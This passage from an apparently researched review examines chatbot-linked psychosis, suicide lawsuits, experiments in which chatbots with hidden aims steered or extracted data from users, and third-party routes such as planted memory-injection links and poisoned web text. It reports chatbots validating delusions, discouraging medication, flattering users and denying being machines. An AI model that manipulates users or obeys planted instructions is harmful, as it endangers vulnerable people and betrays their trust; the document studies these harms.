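The records partly support this objection. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 24 had received outpatient treatment before and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The raters judged that chatbot use had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Diel and colleagues also describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. That study provides little evidence about delusions, though.

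The best reply is that a chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't start. The Vanderbilt raters put 18 of the 28 patients in this category. A chatbot could worsen an illness by making a false belief more elaborate, keeping someone awake or talking them out of treatment. Talking someone out of treatment would matter even if drugs had caused the whole episode. Østergaard argues that there is already enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His caution is reasonable, but his study did not compare patients who used chatbots with similar patients who didn't.

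In the Vanderbilt results, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who had used AI neutrally. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, clinicians may search harder for a trigger when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so be more likely to record the patient's online activity.

A trial could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could recruit patients with psychosis who already use chatbots, randomly assign half to a plan like the "no ChatGPT" one, and compare how quickly the two groups recover.

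The uncertainty about causes also feeds a dispute over whether "AI psychosis" is a useful category. Tong and colleagues point out that the reported cases probably include several different things:

- a psychotic illness that takes AI as its subject;
- psychosis that stress involving AI triggers in a vulnerable person;
- strongly held ideas that flattery reinforces but that fall short of psychosis;
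- a mood disorder, such as mania, with beliefs about AI.

They still use the term "AI-induced psychosis" and explain that they don't mean "induced" as a claim about causes, but many readers will miss this. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a disease.

Supporters of a separate diagnosis can point out that many patients have delusions without hallucinations, believe that they have made a great discovery or think that the chatbot is conscious. A new diagnosis would be useful if these patients also recovered differently or needed different treatment, but nobody has shown that they do. The 28 Vanderbilt patients had a range of established diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and brief psychotic disorder. Doctors can record chatbot use as a possible aggravating factor alongside an existing diagnosis.

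### What a vivid case can establish

Shah and Morrin's transcript is enough to establish that a widely used chatbot could discourage a manic patient from taking prescribed medication. It can't show how often this happens, because doctors and journalists choose striking cases to report. A case in which a chatbot persuaded a patient to take his medication would be unlikely to appear in a journal.

Coincidence would also produce many alarming cases. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 of them had a first psychotic episode each year whether or not they used it. That would be

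0.0002 × 900,000,000 = 180,000 people.

If only one in a hundred of these people talked to ChatGPT intensively while becoming ill, there would be 1,800 such cases a year even if ChatGPT made no difference to anyone. The small number of published cases doesn't show that the harm is rare, since most patients never appear in a case report.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, want clinicians to report suspected cases as they arise, and patients to donate transcripts that researchers can link to health records. They write that this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

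### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that doctors rarely see, such as internal documents and complete chat logs. But a complaint gives only one side's allegations, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. A settlement ends a case without deciding who was right. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held an operator liable for a death or delusion linked to its chatbot.

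Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her complaint quotes romantic and sexual exchanges, and a final conversation in which a character asked him to "come home" to it. When he had written about suicide earlier, the character had told him not to hurt himself. The messages are strong evidence that a child was in a romantic relationship with a chatbot on the app, but they can't establish how much that relationship contributed to his death.

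Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had designed its characters to seem human and to keep children talking, without adequate safeguards. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers its characters' output. Google said that it had not designed or managed the app.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output counted as speech. She also ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product and sue over defects in its design, though not over the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

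The ruling made it harder for operators to end such cases early on free speech grounds. It did not establish that the design was defective or had caused the death, and no jury will decide either question because the parties settled in January 2026.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the viewpoint by Morrin and colleagues, he had talked to ChatGPT for months about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, in more than 3,000 messages. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, offered to help with a note and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice. They also say OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

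The parents also allege that OpenAI tried to make users dependent by giving ChatGPT a memory, a humanlike manner and a habit of agreeing with them, and that it cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o before a Google product. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide to keep users engaged.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its formal answer, the company said that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use by bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

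Both sides' descriptions of the messages could be accurate. Suppose that ChatGPT had a 99% chance of responding safely to each message about suicide. Over 100 such messages, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

We therefore can't tell from the number of good replies whether a bad one did harm. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. A court would still have to decide whether the harmful replies contributed to his death, which is difficult if he was already suicidal. The case doesn't appear to have reached a verdict.

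### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT online. Morrin and colleagues describe several in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his beliefs that his mother had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. It alleges that ChatGPT's agreeable design and memory deepened her son's delusions over months and directed them at her. It also says OpenAI refused to hand over the complete logs. Her son chose which conversations to post, so the posted ones can't show whether ChatGPT challenged him at other times. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. No court appears to have ruled on whether the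 company was responsible.

The case differs from the others because Adams was not the user. OpenAI can't argue that she broke terms she had accepted, as it can with Raine. If the estate's account is right, a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions can endanger people who have never used it.

Other plaintiffs say they were ill before they used ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot worsened delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide. American courts can hold a defendant liable for making an existing condition worse, so proof of earlier illness would not automatically defeat such a claim. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

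### Lawsuits by states

States have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies. The state alleges that the company presented its app as harmless entertainment while its characters manipulated children, exposed them to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. By then the company had stopped offering minors open-ended chat, and it said it was investing in their safety.

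Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users about "behavioral addiction", according to *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* (State AG Report). The state cites chat logs connected to an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

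Some of Florida's evidence about ChatGPT's design is weaker than it sounds. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The right answer to many questions is yes, so the ratio alone can't show that ChatGPT agreed when it shouldn't have. OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update was sycophantic, but described this as an unintended result of changes to training.

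On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia). Their attorneys general are all Republicans except Arizona's, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to increase engagement, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

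OpenAI responds that it has built parental controls, reminders to take breaks and special protections for teenagers. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. A few teenagers could still be using it very heavily. If 1% used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would be about 13 minutes. The most serious allegations concern a small minority of users, so to answer them OpenAI would need to publish how use is distributed.

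The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make it change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. In August 2026, Meta settled similar suits over social media for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children.

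These cases may end without settling whether the products caused any particular person's psychosis or death. A state can generally win a consumer protection case by proving that a company misled the public about safety. The private lawsuits are more likely to test causation, if any reach a verdict.

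## Experiments in which a chatbot works against its user

Case reports and lawsuits can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what that person would have done without it. Experiments can give better evidence of that. Several research teams have given a chatbot an aim hidden from its users, and compared those users with people who talked to an ordinary chatbot, read printed arguments or texted a human. The teams measured what people chose, how much they revealed about themselves and whether they did what the chatbot asked.

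### Hidden aims in emotional decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 233 adults in China and on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person worked through three written scenarios. For 117 people, the scenarios involved resolving emotional problems, and for the other 116, they involved buying something, such as a fitness tracker. In each scenario, participants rated four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated them again.

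One scenario describes a falling-out with a close friend who doesn't understand why the other person feels hurt. The researchers considered it best to contact the friend, explain the hurt and listen to the friend's side. The other three options were to step away from the friendship, confront the friend and let the anger out, or accept the blame. The researchers chose these because earlier studies link avoidance, venting and self-blame to depression and anxiety.

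The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots. The first, a neutral one, tried to help the user find the most suitable option. The second had a hidden incentive to steer the user away from the best option and towards a particular harmful one, which in the quarrel was venting anger at the friend. The third had the same incentive and a list of manipulative strategies from psychology, such as flattery and guilt.

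People made a harmful shift in 12.8% of emotional decisions with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden incentive alone and 41.5% with the added strategies. The hidden incentive therefore produced about one extra harmful shift for every three or four decisions:

1 / (0.423 − 0.128) ≈ 3.4.

For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the neutral chatbot, 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its summary.

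A "harmful shift" included moving from one bad option to another, so some of these people were no worse off after the conversation. The average ratings in the emotional scenarios show the change more clearly.

| Chatbot | Best option, before and after | Harmful option the chatbot promoted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.11 → 5.82 |
| Hidden incentive | 6.88 → 6.71 | 5.75 → 7.19 |
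| Hidden incentive and strategies | 7.39 → 7.11 | 5.99 → 6.61 |

The manipulative chatbots hardly lowered people's opinion of the best option. Most of the gap in that column arose because the neutral chatbot raised that opinion, so part of the damage was that people missed out on good advice. The manipulative chatbots did make the harmful option more attractive, until people rated it about as highly as the best one.

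The list of strategies made no detectable difference. This suggests that someone could misuse a chatbot in this way without knowing any psychology, perhaps because the model had already learned such tactics from its training text. But each of the two groups made only 110 to 125 emotional decisions, so the experiment could have missed a rise or fall of around 12 percentage points in the rate of harmful shifts. Obvious tactics may also have put some people off. About 76% of those whose chatbot had the strategies called it helpful, compared with 86% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden incentive, although chance could explain that gap.

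Few people seemed to notice that the chatbot was steering them. In the emotional scenarios, 8% of one manipulated group and 10% of the other mentioned signs of influence, compared with 3% of the neutral group. People were more suspicious about purchases, where 29% of those who faced the added strategies mentioned such signs. The researchers didn't ask about influence directly, so others may have noticed and said nothing.

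All the choices were hypothetical. People may have gone along with the chatbot more readily because no real friendship was at stake, but someone in a real quarrel might be upset and easier to sway. The team also excluded people with a current physical or mental illness, who may be the most vulnerable. If people did make such choices in real life, many might act on them, since three-quarters of the people in the UK advice trial said they had followed a chatbot's ordinary advice.

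### Chatbots built to collect personal information

Knowing someone's worries, income and family circumstances makes it easier to exploit them. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well a chatbot could collect such details. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three freely available models with one of four sets of instructions. Participants talked about whatever they liked for one session and learned the study's purpose only afterwards.

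One set of instructions produced an ordinary chatbot. The "direct" chatbots kept asking for personal information. The "user-benefit" ones answered the user's question first and then asked. The "reciprocal" ones also offered sympathy, told stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

All three malicious types obtained significantly more information than the ordinary chatbots. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), puts the increase at up to 12.5 times. The ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal details and usually received almost none, so even a modest number of disclosures to the malicious ones would give a large multiple, as with the farewell tactics on companion apps.

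The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected more information than the reciprocal ones, although the press release calls the reciprocal approach the most effective. People using the first two kinds noticed, however, and often protected themselves. People expressed discomfort in a third of the conversations with direct chatbots, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Some gave vague answers or invented names. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false information, mostly by checking what people had told the chatbot against their Prolific records. Of these, 33 involved direct or user-benefit chatbots, four involved reciprocal ones and three involved ordinary ones.

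Sympathy therefore yielded fewer details, but more of them were true. People trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones, and none reported feeling uncomfortable. A few found the chatbot's stories artificial, and one asked why an AI needed to know such things. Someone planning fraud or blackmail would probably find a few accurate details from an unsuspecting person more useful than many doubtful ones.

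The team also gave 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% filled in any of it, whereas more than 90% of people who talked to the malicious chatbots revealed something. The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the form group separately and because a chatbot, unlike a form, can keep asking. People also revealed more intimate details in the conversations. One person who wanted honeymoon advice ended up explaining that their mother opposed the marriage.

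Most of what people revealed was less sensitive, such as their age, hobbies and country. The disclosure itself did not hurt them, since the researchers kept the conversations on university computers and let people withdraw their data. The danger is that someone else might misuse the information. Personal details might also make the chatbot slightly more persuasive, as they did in the UK advice trial.

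### A week of friendship before a request

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the trust-building.

The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, 22 people texted two strangers on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One stranger was a person the researchers had trained for six hours. The other was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and pretended to be human. Both followed plans based on fraudsters' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

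On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% of participants (roughly ten people) installed it for the AI, and 18% (roughly four) for the human. Participants also rated the AI higher on trust and connection, and the difference in overall trust was statistically significant (p = 0.007). They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said the conversations were "almost addictive".

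The difference in trust is better established than the difference in compliance, which comes down to about six people. Every participant received both requests, so the comparison depends on those who agreed to only one. If six people agreed only for the AI and none agreed only for the human, the probability of so one-sided a split by chance would be

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%.

If seven people had agreed only when the AI asked and one only when the human asked, the p-value would be about 0.07, which researchers wouldn't usually call significant. The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app, and the human recommended a puzzle app.

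The study shows that a program can keep up a false identity for a week and win enough trust for nearly half of a small group to do it a small favour. A request for money would meet more resistance. The study doesn't show that AI is better at fraud than an experienced criminal, because the human partners may have been easy to beat. They took part during their normal working duties, whereas real fraudsters have months of practice and often work under threat of violence.

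Some participants suspected the AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, one person said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Once told, 20 of the 22 correctly said which partner it was, but by then they were looking back for clues, so this doesn't mean they had known all along.

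People who use a companion app know they are talking to a program, so the result applies most directly to fraud by someone posing as a person. It is less informative about what would happen if an outsider took control of an existing companion. Its users might be more wary because it is an AI, or less wary because they had confided in it for months.

### Tests on thousands of people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran much larger tests at Google DeepMind. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change people's minds about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers gave two versions of the chatbot the same kind of covert goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone. Instead of talking to a chatbot, a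 third group of participants read cards that argued for one side.

The chatbot was most effective in finance. Both versions did better than the cards at strengthening people's existing views, reversing them, and persuading people to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. On public policy, both changed more people's minds and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but made no detectable difference to donations.

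The chatbot was least successful with health. The version with only a covert goal strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did. The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but neither version detectably changed whether people gave up part of their bonus to try a supplement or asked to see an adviser. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made it harder for the chatbot to outperform them. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and the researchers suspect that the model's built-in safety rules made it less engaging on this topic.

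As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, explicit instructions to manipulate often added little. In the policy conversations, the version told to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies and the other version in 8.8%, yet the two were about equally effective. Because the two studies used different models and topics, their agreement strengthens the case that a hidden goal can be enough to sway users. However, the version told to manipulate strengthened more views in finance and reversed more in health.

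The counts of manipulative replies are uncertain because an AI judge produced them. The judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples but on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, but this doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

The word "harmful" in the title refers mainly to the methods. The researchers randomly chose which side the chatbot argued for, so it steered some people towards the safer investment, which could have benefited them. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, describes the concern as AI altering thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". The experiments show that a chatbot can covertly alter people's choices, but not that the participants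 were harmed.

In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes three even larger experiments that it ran with several universities, testing 19 models on over 700 political issues with more than 76,000 people. According to Akbulut and colleagues, this research found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, and that tailoring messages to individuals had only small effects. If the same were true of personal advice, a chatbot could mislead someone about a partner or a job by giving them plausible but one-sided information, without a detailed psychological profile of them.

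Findings about politics may not apply to personal life, though. In the Google DeepMind experiments, success on one subject didn't reliably predict success on another, and results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects that still need testing.

### Lasting unhappiness and the limits of research ethics

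None of the four experiments on manipulation, disclosure and fraud tested whether a hostile chatbot left people unhappier weeks later. Sabour and colleagues measured hypothetical choices, Zhan and colleagues measured disclosure and trust, and the other two teams measured beliefs, trust and small actions. A person could reveal their age or choose the wrong response to a hypothetical quarrel and feel no worse the next day. Participants used the chatbots for between one session and one week. The political experiments didn't test for lasting unhappiness either, since they concerned people's opinions.

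The missing experiment is hard to run ethically. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing participants real harm would be indefensible. Gressel and colleagues limited their study to seven days partly because a longer deception could have created stronger attachments. They screened out people in severe distress, set up automatic alerts for worrying messages, had staff review the chats twice a day and planned to stop any conversation that seemed to be doing serious harm. They recorded no adverse events, but a study that stops at the first sign of serious distress can't measure how bad the distress would have become.

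Researchers who deceive participants also normally have to tell them the truth at the end. Straight after the experiment, Sabour's team explained which options were best and why the others could do harm. This protects participants, but a questionnaire a month later would then measure the effect of manipulation followed by a correction, which victims outside a laboratory might never receive.

Because of these precautions, the experiments probably underestimate the harm that a hostile chatbot could do to a vulnerable person. But they could also overestimate it, because the researchers asked participants to keep talking for a set time, whereas an ordinary user can leave a chatbot that makes them miserable. A chatbot designed to make its users unhappy would have to stay pleasant enough that they came back. People liked the reciprocal chatbots and the AI friend on WhatsApp, which suggests that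 chatbots with other hidden aims can do this.

The closest evidence on wellbeing comes from trials in which nobody was trying to hurt the participants, such as the French trial and the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. If chatbots can leave people lonelier or less satisfied with their social lives when nobody intends it, a deliberate attempt to isolate someone might do more damage, though this is a guess.

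Researchers could test part of this without harming anyone by protecting some people from the deception. For example, they could recruit likely targets of fraud, teach a random half to recognise an AI posing as a friend, and compare loneliness and depression in the two groups some months later. If the trained group had fallen for fewer such approaches and were less lonely and depressed, that would be evidence of how the deception affects people. The researchers could then offer the training to the other half.

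## How third parties could reach a user through a chatbot

In the experiments on manipulation, researchers recruited participants and gave them a chatbot designed to manipulate them. An outsider has to reach users another way, such as by building something people will choose to use, paying the operator, interfering with a chatbot someone already uses, or stealing what the person has told it.

These routes suit attackers with different aims. Fraudsters and advertisers want money, and any unhappiness they cause is a side effect. A fraudster may prefer victims to feel content while they keep paying. A blackmailer needs the victim to be afraid, but only until the victim pays. A vengeful former partner may want the victim to suffer, and so has a reason to continue even when there is no money to gain.

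| Route | Likely attacker | Access needed | Victim's unhappiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive character or app | Fraudster, extremist recruiter | An account on a platform, or an app of one's own | Usually a side effect |
| Paid influence | Advertiser, buyer of a chatbot company | The operator's agreement | Side effect |
| Planted text | Marketer, fraudster | A link or web page that the assistant will read | Usually a side effect |
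| Stolen chat records | Blackmailer | An unprotected or hacked database | Means of getting money |
| Control of the account, or a bot about the victim | Abusive partner, stalker | A password, or personal details of the victim | Often the aim |
| Attack on selected people | State | A tampered model or a hacked device | Means to a political or military end |

### Deceptive characters and apps

An attacker may need little more than an account to publish a deceptive character on a platform such as Character.AI. The character can also deny being a machine. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes the answers companions gave in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you", while a companion on another service, Nastia, said it was "not quite human". Most users would take Oscar Wilde's answer as part of the role-play,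 but a confused or very lonely person might not.

It is hard to tell from a conversation whether anyone meant a character to do harm. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a sexual exchange between a researcher posing as a 12-year-old and a Character.AI character who gave his age as 21. After the platform filtered a message, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. A predator might do the same, but so might a model continuing a story about a predator.

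Professionals who deal with online abuse say that people already build chatbots for hostile purposes. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, fraud and violent extremism. Participants said that extremist recruitment bots existed. They said extremists ran some of them, while others were ordinary agreeable chatbots that encouraged users who already wanted to carry out an attack. The participants had direct experience, but their accounts don't show how many people such bots have recruited.

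The experts also explained that, with chatbots, a romance fraudster who once texted a few people by hand can now supervise many automated conversations from one screen. A trick that works on one person in 500 is hardly worth the effort for a fraudster who can court 20 people at a time, but one whose software courts 1,000 can expect two victims. Automation could therefore make fraud profitable even if each conversation were no more persuasive than before.

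The workshops didn't measure the effect on victims' wellbeing. Victims of romance fraud may grieve for the supposed partner as well as the money. One participant in the week-long WhatsApp experiment lost no money but was still shocked to learn that a new friend wasn't real.

### Paid influence and the sale of a companion

An advertiser can pay the operator. A gambling firm, for example, might pay to have a companion mention its games. Some companion apps already carry ordinary advertising. There appears to be no public evidence that any operator has sold recommendations in a companion's own words, or of how such recommendations affected users' wellbeing.

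The experiments with hidden incentives suggest that such recommendations could change what people buy. Whether they made users unhappy would depend on the product and the timing.

A third party can also become the operator by buying the company. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and has found a buyer. If the court approves the sale, the new owner will receive adult users' chat histories. Brinsa reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package including the app and the histories, on terms that depend on transferring the records without asking users again.

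A buyer of the chat records would have lawful access to the kind of material that a blackmailer would have to steal. People who confided in a character chose to trust one company, and they can't know what the next owner will do. The buyer may want the records only to keep the characters running, though, and users might be more upset to lose the characters.

### Text planted where an assistant will read it

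The best evidence of outsiders tampering with assistants comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already typed in, containing a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this as a memory, it could favour the company when the user asks for advice on a health problem weeks later.

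Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and some used free, ready-made tools advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

These figures count only attempts. Microsoft says the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it no longer worked on Copilot, the company's own assistant. The researchers didn't report how many people clicked or whether any of them followed worse advice as a result. The article's examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses everything on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

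A malicious person could use the same method to plant a crueller instruction, such as telling the assistant to discourage the user from seeing friends. A marketer wouldn't profit from this, and it would be a clumsy way to hurt a particular person, because that person would have to click the link. An assistant might also be less willing to save an openly harmful instruction than a request to trust a website, but we can't tell from Microsoft's survey because it looked at marketing links.

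Outsiders can also get false information into a chatbot's answers without breaking into the chatbot, by planting it on the open web. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* describes an experiment, announced in April 2026, in which researchers in Sweden invented a disease called "Bixonimania". Several AI programs presented it as real, and some peer-reviewed papers cited it. Nobody else had written about the disease, so nothing on the web contradicted the researchers. Planting a false claim about depression or divorce would be harder because it would compete with a great deal of accurate text.

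Companion apps can have more direct weaknesses. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a flaw in one companion or chatbot app that would let any other app on the same phone insert code into the conversation, though an attacker would first have to get a malicious app onto the phone. Oversecured, which sells security testing for apps, did not report any attack on a user.

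### Stolen conversations and blackmail

Leaks are the best documented of these routes. They often required no skilled hacking, because the operators had left their databases open. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat exposed intimate conversations from more than 400,000 users. Researchers at the news outlet Cybernews found the unprotected server, which went offline in mid-September 2025. Fox News reported that it was unclear whether criminals had copied the data before then.

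A much larger leak involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to models from several companies. A researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that some users had asked the app to write suicide notes. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) instead puts the app's leak at 406 million records from more than 18 million users. It also says the security firm CovertLabs found leaks in 196 of 198 mostly AI-powered iPhone apps. That share would apply to AI apps in general only if the firm had picked the 198 at random.

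In these cases, only researchers are known to have seen the data. The same is true of 302.ai, a service that exposed more than 144,000 chat logs. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports no confirmed malicious access.

In April 2026, someone posted the database of MyLovely.AI, an "AI girlfriend" app, on a dark web forum, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026). The database covered 106,362 registered users and included email addresses, explicit images and the exact requests people had typed. It held only about 70,000 requests, so at least a third of the users had none in the leak. For users whose requests were leaked, a blackmailer would have both an embarrassing text and an email address to send a threat to.

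A leak can also harm people who never used a chatbot. FlirtAI gives dating advice on screenshots of its users' private chats. It left more than 160,000 of these screenshots unprotected, and its users seem to have been mostly teenagers, according to TechRadar's *AI ‘wingman’ app leaks 160,000 screenshots of private chats*. Each screenshot could show messages from the other person, who may never have heard of the app.

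We lack evidence that anyone has blackmailed a user with these records, but extortionists do use AI in other ways. In Kelley and colleagues' workshops, one participant described helping a man whom someone was trying to extort with an AI-generated sexual image of him. Forging an image requires only a photograph of the victim, which is easier to find than a stolen chat log. A real conversation could still be more frightening, because the victim knows it is genuine and it may reveal things that no forger could guess.

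Leaked chats might hurt people even without blackmail, by causing shame or worry about who has read the messages. Researchers could test this by comparing anxiety among people whose chats leaked with anxiety among users of a similar app that had no leak. They would need to account for the distress of being told about the leak, since some victims might never have found out otherwise.

### Threats against a copied companion

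Companions might also make possible a kind of extortion that has no human equivalent. Knox and colleagues suggest that criminals could copy someone's companion, subject the copy to simulated torture and demand money to stop. This is conjecture; they present no actual case and note that the writer Ted Chiang had explored the idea in fiction.

Copying a companion looks technically feasible, because much of what makes it recognisable is stored text, such as its character description and its record of past conversations. A criminal who stole that text could use it with another model to produce a fair imitation. The criminal might not need to torture the copy, since a faked transcript of the torture would look the same to the victim.

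Whether people would pay is much less certain. Some evidence suggests that a machine's apparent distress can influence people's behaviour. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a robot on if it fearfully objected to being turned off. The Replika users who expected to grieve for their companion more than for a favourite brand might also take such a threat seriously. But leaving a robot on costs nothing, and many users would reason that a copy on a stranger's computer isn't their companion, or that it can't feel pain.

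The victim also could not check that the criminal had deleted the copy after being paid. People blackmailed with stolen photographs face the same problem, and some pay anyway. The threat would probably work only on a small group of people who are deeply attached to a companion and believe it can suffer. They could be badly hurt even if they refused to pay.

### Partners, former partners and stalkers

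An abusive partner may need no technical skill to exploit a victim's chatbot. Someone who knows the password, or can pick up an unlocked phone, could read what the victim has told the chatbot about the relationship, including any plan to leave. Assistants also let users save standing instructions and edit what the software remembers. The partner could use these settings to make the chatbot's answers favor the partner in every argument, and the victim might mistake those answers for a neutral opinion.

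The risk that an abuser could harm a victim through her chatbot account deserves more research than it has received. The abuser may want to control her or make her suffer, knows which remarks will hurt, and can return to the account every day. A fraudster rarely has the same motive, knowledge and access. However, no study appears to have measured how often this abuse happens or how it affects victims. An abuser who has the victim's phone can also read her messages and track where she goes, so the chatbot might add little to the harm.

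A stalker can instead build a chatbot that poses as the victim. In early 2025, a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor over several years. Prosecutors said he had given chatbots her address and other personal details, and had them pose as her and invite strangers to her home. The federal offence involves conduct that causes, or could be expected to cause, serious fear or distress, so the case is stronger evidence of an attack on someone's wellbeing than any of the leaks or marketing schemes. However, the chatbots were only part of a longer campaign.

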